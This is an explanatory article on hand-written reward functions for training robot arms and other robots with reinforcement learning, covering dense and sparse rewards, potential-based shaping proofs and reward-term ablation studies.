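# Hand-designed reward functions in robotic manipulation learning

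## How a robot arm is trained with a reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical score. In robotic manipulation, the part of robotics that deals with grasping, moving and assembling objects, the program controls an arm, and the score comes from a reward function, a rule that gives the robot a number at each time step. An engineer usually writes this rule by hand, deciding which events add points and which subtract them, then trains the arm, watches the result, and often adjusts the numbers and trains again. The training algorithm has no other description of the task, so it optimizes for points even when they don't match what the engineer intended.

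### Observation, action, reward

At each time step in training, the robot receives an observation, takes an action and gets a reward. The scene changes, and the loop repeats. MotrixLab's documentation for *Franka Lift Cube*, a simulated task for a research arm with seven joints, lists typical observations and actions. The observation contains the angles and speeds of the joints, the position and orientation of the cube, the target position and the previous action. The action consists of eight numbers, one offset for each of the seven joints and one that opens or closes the gripper.

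The policy is the learned rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does, nowadays a neural network. One attempt at the task is an episode, and a recorded attempt is a rollout. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. *Knowledge-Guided Manipulation Using Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Narendra, Maribjonov et al., 2026) sets it to 0.99 for all tasks. At that value, a reward 50 steps away counts about 61% as much as the same reward received now, and one 100 steps away counts about 37% as much.

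Two training algorithms are common in this field. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) runs the current policy for a batch of attempts, then updates it to favor actions that turned out better than expected. It limits how much each update can change the policy and discards the batch afterward. Soft actor-critic (SAC) stores old experience and learns from it repeatedly. It also adds a bonus for varied actions, which keeps the arm exploring.

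Engineers do most of this training in a simulator, a program that computes the physics of the arm and the objects, partly because it can produce far more practice than a physical arm in the same time. Narendra and colleagues ran 1,024 simulated copies of a task side by side on one workstation and completed 400 million time steps in under 15 hours. A single physical arm taking 60 steps a second would need 77 days without a pause. Lin, Sachdev and colleagues (2025) add in *Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Based Dexterous Manipulation on Humanoids* that learning on hardware places heavy demands on maintenance, controllers and safety. A simulator also stores the exact position of every object, which a hand-written reward usually needs and a physical robot has to estimate from its sensors.

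Policies trained in simulation can fail on a real robot because simulated physics never quite matches real physics. When Lin and colleagues trained policies with their best-matched model of the robot, 8 of 10 could grasp an object on the physical machine, compared with none of the 10 trained with the worst-matched model. Narendra and colleagues did not test on hardware, so their results hold only for simulation.

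### A reward for picking up and placing a cube

Narendra and colleagues give a general formula that covers most hand-written manipulation rewards. In slightly simplified notation it reads:

r = α·S + w·ΔΦ + β·E − λ₁‖a‖² − λ₂‖Δq‖² − λ₃·C − λ₄

S is 1 when the task succeeds and 0 otherwise. ΔΦ is the change since the last step in Φ, a score assigned to each state, which might rise as the gripper nears the object. This kind of term is called potential-based shaping. E stands for events specific to the task. The remaining terms penalize large actions (a), large joint movements (Δq) and collisions (C), and subtract a fixed amount at every step. The other Greek letters and w are reward weights, which multiply the terms before they are added up. The engineer has to choose all of these weights.

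Filling in the template for one task shows how it works. The arm must pick up a cube and bring it to a goal point above the table. The distance formulas and the success test below come from ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.pick_cube*, part of an open-source collection of simulated tasks. The weights are invented, though of an ordinary size:

r = 1·reach + 1·grasp + 1·lift + 2·place + 5·success − 0.01·‖a‖² − 0.5·collision

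In state A, the empty gripper is 10 cm from the cube and moving fast (‖a‖² = 0.8), and the arm has just hit the table. In state B, the gripper is holding the cube, 1 cm from the cube's centre, and moving slowly (‖a‖² = 0.2). The cube is 10 cm above the table and 6 cm from the goal.

| Term | Rule | Weight | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 1 − tanh(5 × distance from gripper to cube, in metres) | 1 | 0.538 | 0.950 |
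| Grasp | 1 while the gripper holds the cube | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lift | 1 while the held cube is at least 4 cm up | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Place | 1 − tanh(5 × distance from cube to goal), only while the gripper holds the cube | 2 | 0 | 1.417 |
| Success | 1 while the cube is within 2.5 cm of the goal and the arm is still | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Action penalty | squared size of the action | −0.01 | −0.008 | −0.002 |
| Collision penalty | 1 when the arm hits anything but the cube | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
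| **Total** | | | **0.030** | **4.365** |

The function tanh maps any distance to a value between 0 and 1. NVIDIA's tutorial *Custom Reward Functions* recommends it because it gives a stronger signal than a plain linear error as the arm nears the target. However, the signal is weak far from the target. Moving the gripper from 10 cm to 9 cm from the cube raises the reach term by 0.040, while moving it from 50 cm to 49 cm raises it by 0.0014, almost thirty times less.

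With the same reward weights, the rule for ending an episode can determine whether the arm earns more by finishing the task or by hovering just short of the goal. Suppose the arm reaches state B with 30 steps left. If it hovers there, it collects 4.365 per step, or about 114 in total after discounting. If it finishes the task and the episode continues, it collects about 9.85 per step, or 256 in total after discounting, so finishing is better. But if the episode ends on success, as it does in the tasks of Narendra and colleagues, the arm collects 9.85 only once by finishing, and hovering earns more than eleven times as much. The arm may still not learn to hover in a given training run, even though hovering earns more.

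Designers avoid this problem in several ways. ManiSkill replaces the whole sum with a fixed reward of 5 on success, when the other terms together cannot exceed 4. robosuite, another open-source simulation toolkit, gives up to 0.1 for reaching in its pick-and-place task, 0.35 for grasping, up to 0.5 for lifting, up to 0.7 for hovering over the right bin and 1.0 for success. It uses the highest of these values instead of their sum, and by default runs every episode to a fixed length. SAPIEN's *Basic Manipulation*, a tutorial on lifting a block, adds 100 points when the block is high enough. The ΔΦ term in the general formula avoids the problem by rewarding change, so an arm that stands still gets nothing from it.

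Designers have no agreed scale for the numbers in a reward function. For lifting a cube, robosuite's dense reward gives reaching and lifting the same maximum of 1. MotrixLab weights approaching the cube at 1.5 and lifting it at 30, and it raises its penalties on jerky and fast motion a thousandfold after 10,000 steps of training. SAPIEN notes that such definitions are "usually heuristically designed", meaning that people choose the values by trial and error.

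Rewards for hands with several fingers need more than a single distance from gripper to object, because it matters which finger touches what. Lin and colleagues trained a humanoid robot with two such hands and built every reward from contact goals and object goals. A contact goal specifies where the fingertips should touch the object. The engineer places markers on the object's surface, and each fingertip earns 1/(1 + αd), where d is its distance to the nearest marker and α sets how fast the reward falls as d grows. An object goal specifies where the object should be. Grasping and lifting need one contact goal and one object goal. Passing a block from hand to hand needs two such pairs in sequence, with a switch that turns off the first hand's pair and turns on the second's. The robot also earns a bonus at the end of each stage, and the bonus grows from stage to stage. On the physical robot,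 the best policies succeeded in 62.3% of trials at grasping an object and moving it to a target, 80% at lifting a large box and 52.5% at the handover.

### Why engineers leave the sparse reward

Dense rewards, such as the cube example above, give the robot a score at every step. They replace sparse rewards, which are much simpler and give a nonzero score only when the task is complete. In *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation* (2025), for example, a simulated arm receives 1 for picking up a block and placing it within 0.05 units of the target, and 0 otherwise. This rule is hard to get wrong because it nearly restates the task. States A and B score 0.030 and 4.365 under the dense rule, but both score 0 under the sparse one.

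A reward given only when the cube reaches the goal is hard to learn from, because an untrained policy moves the arm more or less at random, and random motion almost never picks up a cube and carries it to a given spot. Suppose, optimistically, that an untrained arm reaches the cube in one episode out of 100, that one reach in 100 leads to a grasp, and that one grasp in 100 ends at the goal. The arm then succeeds, on average, once in a million episodes, which is 50 million steps at 50 steps per episode. Until the first success, every episode returns zero, so no action scores better than any other and an algorithm like PPO has no signal for improving the policy.

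Chopra, Prabhu and colleagues (2026) compared sparse and dense rewards in *Support2Sim*, a system that turns photographs into simulated scenes. They trained a simulated arm with PPO on four tasks, such as placing a banana on a box, and for each task changed only the reward. The sparse reward was 1 for success at the final step. The dense reward increased through the stages of approach, alignment, grasp, lift, transport and release, with penalties for disturbing other objects. Each run lasted about three million steps. To make learning easier under both rewards, 40% of training episodes began partway through the task, with the hand above the object, already gripping it, or holding it over the goal.

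With the sparse reward, the arm did not reach the object in any of the four tasks from ordinary starting positions. The dense reward got it to the object in all four, and it lifted the banana in 119 of 128 test trials. It completed no task under either reward. The tasks were feasible, since policies trained to copy 3,000 scripted demonstrations per task succeeded in 91% of trials on average. Training lasted only three million steps, less than a hundredth of what Narendra and colleagues used on their own tasks, so the comparison does not show how either reward would perform with more training.

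### Stating a goal and guiding a search

A reward function specifies what the designer wants and guides the search for a policy that achieves it. *DenseReward* (2026), a paper on learned rewards for manipulation, separates these roles explicitly, using a sparse success signal to set the objective and a dense signal to give credit for the states in between. Narendra and colleagues do the same with hand-written terms, using distances to guide motion and one-time rewards for reaching the goal.

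An engineer can tell the terms' jobs apart by asking whether it would matter if the finished robot ignored a term. The reach term is a shaping term because it only guides learning, and nobody wants a gripper near a cube for its own sake. The success term and the collision penalty both state the goal, since the engineer wants the cube delivered without damage to the table. The algorithm receives only one number per step, without these labels, so a point for guidance counts exactly as much as a point for the goal, and in the hovering example the robot could earn more from guidance.

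Some reward terms both define the task and make it easier to learn. When Lin and colleagues moved the contact markers on a box from its sides to its top and bottom, the policies they trained in simulation took hold of the box at the new places. The markers are part of the task if the engineer cares where the hands go. Otherwise, they restrict the behaviour only to make it easier to learn.

Success has to be measured separately from the reward. A task metric, such as the share of attempts that succeed, measures what the designer wants. ManiSkill computes success and the dense reward in separate functions. A routine training log shows how the two can differ. Isaac Lab Arena's *Environment Setup and Validation*, a guide to a simulated lifting task, prints each reward term after one round of training, when the policy is still close to random. The log shows 0.105 for lifting the object and 0.0000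 for reaching it. The arm most likely lifted nothing, because the object starts at a height of 5.5 cm and the task counts it as lifted above 4 cm.

Rewards matter in training a robot arm, but it is hard to say how much. The form of the reward might help the arm learn faster or get further with the same amount of training. It might also decide the final result, or a better algorithm, easier starting positions or more simulated steps might have made up the difference. When a robot does something nobody wanted, the cause may be reward misspecification, a mismatch between what the reward encourages and what the designer wants, or it may be a fault in the simulator, the sensors or the training.

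## What can be proved about added reward terms

In the cube example, an arm could earn more by hovering than by finishing. One can calculate how large a bonus would prevent this, and a 1999 theorem describes a kind of added reward term that cannot cause the problem. Both results apply to the policy with the highest possible return, which training may not find.

### How large the bonus must be

Suppose an arm earns 0.5 per step for holding a cube near its goal and 10 once for placing it, which ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.99. Placing the cube at once is worth 10. Hovering for 200 steps is worth

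0.5 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99¹⁹⁹) = 0.5 × (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) / 0.01 ≈ 43.3

With no time limit, hovering forever is worth 0.5 / 0.01 = 50. Hovering for k steps and then placing the cube is worth 50 − 40 × 0.99ᵏ, which is always less, so the best policy never places the cube. With a 200-step limit, the best policy hovers for 199 steps and places the cube on the last one, collecting 44.6. A policy can do this only if it observes the time, and the typical observations listed earlier do not include a clock.

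A bonus above 43.3 makes placing the cube at once better than hovering for all 200 steps, but some delay may still be worthwhile. With a bonus of 45, one more step of hovering adds 0.5 and shrinks the bonus by 1%, or 0.45, so waiting is slightly better. Waiting stops being worthwhile only when 1% of the bonus exceeds 0.5, which means a bonus above 50. In general, the bonus has to exceed c / (1 − γ), where c is the reward for each step of hovering and γ is the discount factor. With c = 0.5, the threshold is 25 at a discount factor of 0.98 and 500 at 0.999. Raising the discount factor for some other reason can therefore bring the hovering back, even if the reward function stays the same.

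Risk raises the threshold further. If half of all attempts to place the cube succeed and the other half lose it permanently, the bonus must exceed 100. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe the same danger for a bicycle that earns points for staying upright as well as for reaching a goal. If turning toward the goal is risky, the best policy may be to ride in circles. The slides suggest balancing the sizes of the rewards, but describe this as tricky in practice.

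In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving toward a goal but did not penalize it for driving away, and it drove in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduce the problem to a short row of states with the goal at one end. Each move loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. If every move toward the goal earns 3 extra points, one move forward and one move back together earn 2 − 1 = 1, and the agent can repeat the pair forever. If every move back also loses 3 extra points, the pair earns 2 − 4 = −2, the same as without the extra points.

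### Potential-based shaping

The slides present a paper of the same title by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), which turns this repair into a general rule. The engineer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following term to the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the training algorithm's discount factor. The theorem is that the old and new rewards have the same optimal policies, whatever potential the engineer chooses.

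The proof needs only addition. Over an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_N, the discounted shaping terms add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … + γᴺ⁻¹[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_N₋₁)]

The quantity γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. So does γ²Φ(s₂), and so on down the line. A sum that collapses in this way is a telescoping sum, and what remains is

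γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero where the episode ends, the total is −Φ(s₀). The policy does not affect the starting state, so the shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. Starting the sum at a later state s gives a shift of −Φ(s) for every action available there, so the best action in each state also stays the same. Klassen adds that shaping does not change the differences in return between policies, so a near-optimal policy under the shaped reward is also near-optimal under the original.

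In the hovering example, the engineer could replace the 0.5 per step with a potential of 8 in states where the arm holds the cube near the goal, and 0 in all others. Bringing the cube there earns 0.99 × 8 = 7.92. Each further step of hovering earns 0.99 × 8 − 8 = −0.08, and placing the cube earns 10 − 8 = 2. Hovering forever has a discounted total of −8, so placing the cube at once is better by 10, which is the size of the bonus. With a potential of 80, the difference would still be 10. A constant weight on a potential-based term therefore cannot change which policy is best, unlike the weight on an ordinary hovering reward.

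### When the guarantee holds

The proof relies on the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) being zero. In an endless task with bounded potentials, discounting shrinks it to zero. But most robot training uses episodes that end, and the policy influences which state they end in. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, constructs a case with two end states. One gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, and the other gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. With γ at 0.99, moving to the unrewarded state earns 990 and moving to the rewarded one earns 109.9. The shaping reverses the best choice whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1.

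Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero at whatever state an episode ends in, including when it ends at a time limit. The same state can keep its usual potential when an episode only passes through it. Grześ had earlier proposed cancelling the shaping term on the last move, but this does not work because the same imbalance can arise one step earlier.

This problem can arise for a robot arm when a collision ends the episode. Suppose states with the cube near the goal have a potential of 20, and the engineer sets the potential to zero on success but forgets to do the same for collisions. Placing the cube then earns 10 − 20 = −10. Hitting the table while still holding the cube near the goal earns 0.99 × 20 − 20 = −0.2 and ends the episode, so the collision is the better choice.

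Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any added term without the potential-based form makes a worse policy look best in some task. Such a term can still be harmless in a particular task. In the cube example, a hovering reward of 0.5 per step is harmless once the bonus for placing exceeds 50. ManiSkill's fixed reward on success is not potential-based either, but it works as long as the episode continues after success. Engineers who use such terms need to know something about the task, such as how long an episode lasts or which states the arm can return to. They may also want to change the best policy, as with a penalty for collisions.

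### Why raw progress is different

It seems natural to leave out the discount factor and reward the plain change in the score, Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Without discounting, this is the potential-based form. With discounting, the terms no longer cancel. Φ(s₁) comes in at full value when the arm reaches s₁ and goes out multiplied by γ when it leaves, so a fraction 1 − γ stays behind. The same happens at every later state. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, work out the total for an endless episode:

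−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) × [Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …]

The bracketed part is the return the arm would get if it received the score itself as its reward at every step. It grows when the arm reaches a high-scoring state early and stays there. Tan and colleagues argue that this encourages a policy to settle in a safe, nearly finished state when completing the task is risky.

Risk matters here because holding still earns nothing under raw progress, so a finish that was sure to succeed would earn more. In an example with invented numbers, an arm has pushed a peg 90% of the way into a hole, for a score of 0.9, and the discount factor is 0.98. The arm can hold still forever or try to finish. A try has a 30% chance of success, which earns a bonus of 1 and ends the episode with a score of 1. Otherwise the peg jams permanently at a score of 0.2. The table gives the expected return from the moment of this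 choice under four rewards.

| Reward | Hold still | Try to finish | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success bonus only | 0 | 0.30 | Try |
| Bonus plus the score at every step | 45 | 7.60 | Hold |
| Bonus plus the raw change in score | 0 | −0.16 | Hold |
| Bonus plus potential-based shaping, with zero potential at the end | −0.90 | −0.60 | Try |

Under potential-based shaping, trying is better than holding still by 0.30, the same margin as with the bonus alone. Rewarding raw progress makes holding still better until the chance of success reaches about 39%. Adding the score itself, as some experts do, favours holding still far more strongly. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* also distinguishes rewarding the current value of Φ from rewarding an improvement in it.

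The general formula from Narendra and colleagues contains a change in score, ΔΦ. The theorem covers such a term only if the code multiplies the new score by γ before subtracting the old one, using the same γ as the training algorithm. If an engineer changes γ from 0.99 to 0.98 in the algorithm but leaves it at 0.99 in the reward function, 0.01 of each later score does not cancel.

### A test on physical robots

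Tan and colleagues tested the potential-based form on physical arms. They trained a reward model on about 3,400 hours of video of robots, simulations and people. The model compares camera images and estimates how much of a task is complete, from 0 to 1. This estimate serves as the potential, and the robot earns a bonus of 1 when the estimate reaches 0.95. Each policy first learned from 20 to 30 human demonstrations, then practised on the robot while a person stepped in to correct unsafe actions.

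On three tasks, the full system succeeded in 85.0% of attempts on average. Removing the policy-invariant shaping lowered success to 41.3%, a drop of 43.7 percentage points and the largest of any ablation in the paper. Tan and colleagues report that the robot learned to reach "good-enough" states and stagnated there, as their analysis predicts. Simplifying how the reward model combines its estimates lowered success by between 15.0 and 22.5 points, and skipping the step that uses one demonstration to adapt the model to a new task lowered it by 21.8.

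The result is direct evidence from hardware that the form of a shaping term can matter a great deal, though it comes from only three tasks. The paper reports one average per variant, with no spread across repeated training runs. It does not specify which reward replaced the potential-based one, but this appears to have been raw progress, based on the argument before the experiment. The scores also came from a trained network, whose errors may have made the problem better or worse than it would be with a hand-written distance.

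The paper also compares the full system with a sparse reward. On ten simulated tasks, the final success rates were almost equal, at 81.0% with shaping and 79.9% without, but shaping cut the number of attempts needed to reach 80% of the final rate from 560 to 395. This is roughly what one would expect from a term that guides the search without changing the best policy. On eight physical tasks, success was 95.2% with shaping and 68.0% with the sparse reward. The theorem doesn't rule out such a gap, because two rewards with the same best policy can still produce different policies after a short training run.

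### Whether shaping speeds up learning

Policy invariance alone does not make training faster. A potential of zero everywhere satisfies the theorem and changes nothing, so any gain has to come from the information in the potential. The ideal potential is the optimal value function V*, which gives the return that the best policy would collect from each state. With Φ = V*, the expected shaped reward in every state is 0 for the best action and negative for any worse one, so the arm could choose well by looking one step ahead.

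In the cube example without the hovering reward, V* is 10 when the arm can place the cube at once and 9.9 one step earlier. With these values as potentials, moving closer earns 0.99 × 10 − 9.9 = 0, while standing still earns 0.99 × 9.9 − 9.9 = −0.099. But an engineer who knew V* would not need to train anything, so practical potentials are rough guesses at it. Ng, Harada and Russell tested such guesses in grid worlds, where a simulated agent moves between squares. One guess was the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, because a move in the chosen direction succeeded 80% of the time. They report that the guesses substantially reduced learning time.

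Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* covers algorithms that store Q-values, which estimate the return from taking a given action in a given state. It shows that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates throughout training as a learner without shaping whose Q-values start at the potentials. The gain from shaping therefore comes from a better initial guess. A neural network has no separate starting value to set for each state, so for robot arms the added reward is usually the easier way to supply that guess.

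Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, go further and calculate how much a good guess can reduce the practice needed. They study tasks with finitely many states and actions and episodes of fixed length H. They start from UCBVI, an existing algorithm that counts how often it has tried each action in each state. It adds an exploration bonus to each value estimate, inversely proportional to the square root of that count, so it favors actions it has rarely tried. Without other information, this kind of exploration has to visit practically every state.

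The extra information is an estimate Ṽ(s) of the optimal value of each state. Gupta and colleagues assume that it is never too low by more than a known factor β:

V*(s) ≤ β × Ṽ(s) for every state s

The algorithm uses the estimate Ṽ in two ways. Bonus scaling multiplies the exploration bonus by Ṽ, so the algorithm explores states with low Ṽ less. Value projection caps the value the algorithm assigns to each state at βṼ(s). Suppose the best available return from a junction is 0.8, and one action leads to a state where Ṽ is 0.2 and β is 1.5. The algorithm can assign that state a value of at most 0.3. After enough visits, it has enough data to rank the action below the alternative and stops choosing it.

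The saving is larger when a rejected action is the only way into a whole region, since the algorithm stops visiting everything behind it. Gupta and colleagues call the states that remain the effective state space. They measure performance by regret, the total return lost during training compared with following the best policy from the start. The main term in their upper limit on regret over T episodes is proportional to

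H × β × Ṽ_max × √(number of remaining states × number of actions × T)

apart from logarithmic factors, where Ṽ_max is the largest value of the estimate. A further term covers the cost of rejecting the bad actions and grows only with the logarithm of T. In their main illustration, an agent starts in the middle of a maze with the goal on one side, and a good estimate rules out the other half. Halving the number of states reduces the square root by about 29%. That is a reduction in the guaranteed limit, and the actual saving can be larger or smaller.

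The assumption has to hold in every state, which is hard to satisfy for a robot arm. A distance-based estimate can be badly wrong when the arm has to move away from the goal to get around an obstacle. If it gives a value of 0.05 to a state worth 0.5, β has to be at least 10. With β = 10, the ceiling on the bad state's value in the example above rises from 0.3 to 2, and the algorithm can no longer reject that state. If the estimate is 0 for a state the arm needs to pass through, no value of β satisfies the assumption.

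Gupta and colleagues tested the method in an open grid of size 8, a corridor of 10 by 10 squares and a double corridor of 10 by 20, averaging over three runs. They made the estimates by multiplying the true optimal values by random factors, so the shaping started from the correct values. The combined method generally learned fastest, and most of the benefit seemed to come from value projection. The gain was much larger in the double corridor, where half the space was useless, than in the single corridor, where all exploration led the same way.

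None of these experiments involves a robot. The tests are in mazes, and the proof is about finite tables. Gupta and colleagues mention object manipulation as a possible application, suggesting that distances between objects could serve as the estimate. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Training Wheels*, nevertheless cite the work as an investigation of how reward formulations affect robotic manipulation learning.

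Gupta and colleagues' algorithm also differs from the usual engineering practice of adding shaping terms directly to the reward. Its exploration bonus fades as visits accumulate, so a mistake in the estimate matters less over time. When they added the same kind of imperfect estimate directly to the reward, the agent got stuck and did not reach the goal. Their result supports the idea that prior knowledge can reduce the practice an agent needs, but it gives no guarantee for an ordinary weighted sum of reward terms.

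### What the proofs leave out

The telescoping argument covers all policies, including those a neural network can represent, so their order is preserved even when the potential uses exact object positions from the simulator and the policy sees only camera images. The argument does not determine which policy training will find. With limited experience, PPO and SAC may stop far from the best policy under either reward. The speed result of Gupta and colleagues does not extend to neural networks, and they note that methods of this kind may behave quite differently with networks.

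Limited training can also make a harmless term unhelpful. With a potential of 20 near the goal, placing the cube gives a reward of −10, while each step of hovering gives only −0.2. Placing is still the better choice, but the discounted losses from hovering take 69 steps to reach 10. An algorithm that poorly estimates rewards that far ahead could learn to avoid placing the cube. A potential can also penalize a necessary action. If a peg has jammed and the arm must pull it out before trying again, a potential based on depth penalizes the arm for pulling. The arm recovers the penalty when the peg goes back in, but only if it explores that far.

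A guarantee about the best policy would not have helped Chopra and colleagues, whose simulated arm completed no task under either reward. They needed to know how much progress the arm could make with the training it had, which has to be tested by experiment.

The theorem also takes the original reward as given. If the engineer sets the collision penalty too low, or defines success so that a cube resting against the gripper counts as placed, potential-based shaping preserves the best policy for that faulty reward. In Robo-Dopamine, the success bonus depends on the reward model's estimate of progress. In a separate test, the model correctly sorted 92.8% of 180 recorded attempts into successful, partly successful and failed ones. A policy that reaches a state the model mistakes for success earns the full bonus, and shaping does not correct this. Tan and colleagues offer an optional safeguard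 that compares progress measured from the start with progress measured back from the goal and gives less weight to the estimate when the two disagree.

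## Experiments that change one part of the reward

The proofs do not establish how a reward term affects the policy that training actually produces, so researchers run ablations. They change one part of the reward, keep the task and the algorithm fixed, train again and compare the results. Many also plot learning curves, which show the success rate or the return during training. Most of these experiments are in simulation, and several use robots other than arms.

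### The form of a distance term

Shirai, Ota and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Pivoting Manipulation with Force and Vision Feedback Using Optimization-based Demonstrations*, trained a simulated robot with SAC to tip a box upright by pushing it against a wall. Two terms in the reward depend on θ, the angle in radians that the box still has to turn:

1 × (π/2 − θ) + 0.075 × θ²

The robot also gets a reward of 10 for success, a small penalty for jerky actions and guidance from demonstrations that a planning program computed beforehand. The ablation kept all of this and used the linear term, the quadratic term or both. Each version was trained both with fixed physics and with domain randomization, which varies properties such as mass, friction and box size so that the policy can also work on a real robot. The table gives the average final angle of the box over 50 test episodes. Upright is 90°,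 and anything within 5° of it counts as success.

| Orientation reward | Fixed physics | Randomized physics |
|---|---|---|
| Linear term only | 88.1° | 70.1° |
| Quadratic term only | 0.0° | 0.0° |
| Both terms | 88.9° | 88.2° |

The linear term was enough with fixed physics, but with randomized physics it left the box about 20° short. The final angles had a standard deviation of only 0.59°, so the policy stopped at nearly the same place every time. An engineer who had tested only with fixed physics would have seen a 0.8° difference between using the linear term alone and using both terms, and might well have dropped the quadratic term as useless.

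Shirai and colleagues suggest that the quadratic term gives too little information early in training but strengthens the signal near the goal, where it helps against the noise from randomization. Their formula only partly fits this explanation. The quadratic term has a positive weight of 0.075, so it grows with the error, from zero when the box is upright to 0.185 per step when it lies flat. A policy trained on this term alone can collect that reward by leaving the box where it is, which matches the result of 0.0°. The success bonus may not outweigh this reward, because the discount factor is only 0.9. Leaving the box flat forever yields a discounted total of 1.85 from the quadratic term, which is more than the discounted value of a bonus of 10 that is 17 or more steps away.

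With both terms, the reward rises by about 0.76 per radian at the start and 1 per radian near the goal, so the signal does get relatively stronger toward the end. If the positive sign is a misprint and the code subtracts the squared error, the quadratic term's slope would be steepest at the start and vanish at the goal, which is the opposite of what the explanation describes. The form of the term clearly affected the result of this experiment, but the reason is uncertain.

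A reward can also give a useful signal at every distance by adding two terms with different ranges. Jin, Lan and colleagues (2026) do this in *Autonomous Aerial Manipulation via Contextual Contrastive Meta Reinforcement Learning*, where a quadrotor drone uses a hook to pick up objects by their handles. The drone earns 0.3 × exp(−10d) + 0.3 × exp(−0.5d), where d is the distance in metres from hook to handle. Moving from 2 cm to 1 cm raises the first term by 0.026 and the second by only 0.0015. At 1 m the first term is almost zero, but the second still rises by 0.0009 for each centimetre the hook moves closer. Jin and colleagues report no test of either term alone.

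### Penalties that make inaction the best choice

Jin and colleagues tested a penalty on abrupt changes in the drone's commands. Each action consists of four numbers, one for thrust and three for rotation, and the penalty is a weight times the size of the change since the previous step. They trained the drone in simulation on hooking alone, with weights of 0.02, 0.2 and 2.0. It learned the task only at 0.02, and even then training later became unstable. They then penalized only the part of each change above a threshold, and the drone learned the task at all three weights. They do not report the number of training runs behind each curve.

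An example with invented movements shows why the threshold helps. A drone hovering 1 m from the handle on steady commands earns 0.18 per step. At the handle it would earn 0.6. Suppose that flying there and staying there requires changing each of the four numbers by 0.1 at every step, a total change of size 0.2. At a weight of 2.0, the penalty is 0.4 per step, so the drone's net reward is −0.22 per step when it sets out and only 0.20 after it arrives. Hovering at a distance is about as good and carries no risk. With a threshold of 0.12, the default in the full system, the same movements incur no penalty.

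At a weight of 0.2, the penalty for the same movements is only 0.04 per step, and flying to the handle is clearly the better policy. Training without the threshold still failed, probably because the penalty discouraged exploration. An untrained policy changes its commands a lot from step to step, and holding them steady reduces the penalty immediately, whereas a successful approach requires many coordinated actions. The average change in action stayed very small in the failed runs, which is consistent with this explanation. A threshold removes the pressure to reduce these changes once the movements are smooth enough, so the drone can explore within that limit.

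When Jin and colleagues train the full task of hooking, carrying and releasing, they also leave out all motion penalties until training step 60,000, so the drone first learns to hook and carry with large movements. MotrixLab's cube-lifting task similarly uses weak motion penalties at first and strong ones later.

On the physical drone, removing the speed penalty raised the average speed from 0.80 to 1.10 metres per second and the highest point of the flight from 1.88 to 2.30 metres. Without the penalty on changes in thrust, the drone's thrust varied more abruptly, but it still completed the task, so a success rate would not show the difference. Some ablation studies of robots that touch people also measure contact force, as *Safe Physical Human-Robot Rolling Technique on Realistic Human Models using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does.

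Studies of grasping and reaching both found that too heavy a penalty can make the policy fail at its task. *Towards Affordance-Aware Robotic Dexterous Grasping with Human-like Priors* (2025) penalizes a robot hand for approaching parts of an object that it should not touch. When the weight was too large, the hand avoided the object altogether, and when it was too small, the hand often approached the forbidden parts. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) trained a simulated human arm and found that varying the distance weight over three orders of magnitude made hardly any difference as long as the reward had no penalty for effort. When an effort penalty was included, too large a weight on it made the arm fail.

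These results suggest that the ratio between a penalty and the reward for progress matters more than the exact value of either. However, a modest change to a weight can occasionally reduce performance sharply. *Learning to Grasp the Ungraspable with Emergent Extrinsic Dexterity* (2022) tested three values for each of three reward weights on a task where the table initially blocks the target grasp. Most of the changes made little difference, but raising the weight on position error from 50 to 70 halved performance.

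### Removing a term

Kang, Baek and Lee (2025), in *Scoop-and-Toss*, attached a scoop to one leg of a simulated four-legged robot and trained it with PPO to throw a small cube into a tray on its back. The main part of the reward is

30 × h × exp(−4d)

where h is the height of the cube and d its distance from the centre of the tray, both in metres. The robot also earns a bonus of 100 when the cube lands in the tray, and small penalties discourage jerky or forceful motion. Kang and colleagues removed the height factor, the distance factor and the bonus one at a time. The table shows how often the robot reached each stage of the task.

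| Reward | Approached cube | Scooped it | Tossed it | Loaded it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| No height | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No distance | 20% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| No bonus | 27% | 15% | 14% | 11% |

Because the reward multiplies height by closeness to the tray, the robot earns little unless the cube is both high and close. A cube 0.9 m up but 1 m from the tray earns about 0.5 per step, while a cube 0.5 m up and 0.1 m from the tray earns about 10. Without the distance factor, these values become 27 and 15, so the worse throw scores higher. This is consistent with the only toss under that reward, in which the robot struck the cube with the edge of the scoop and flung it away, to a height of 0.89 m. Without the bonus for landing the cube in the tray, the robot could still earn points from height, and successful throws reached 1.07 m on average, compared with 0.76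 m under the full reward.

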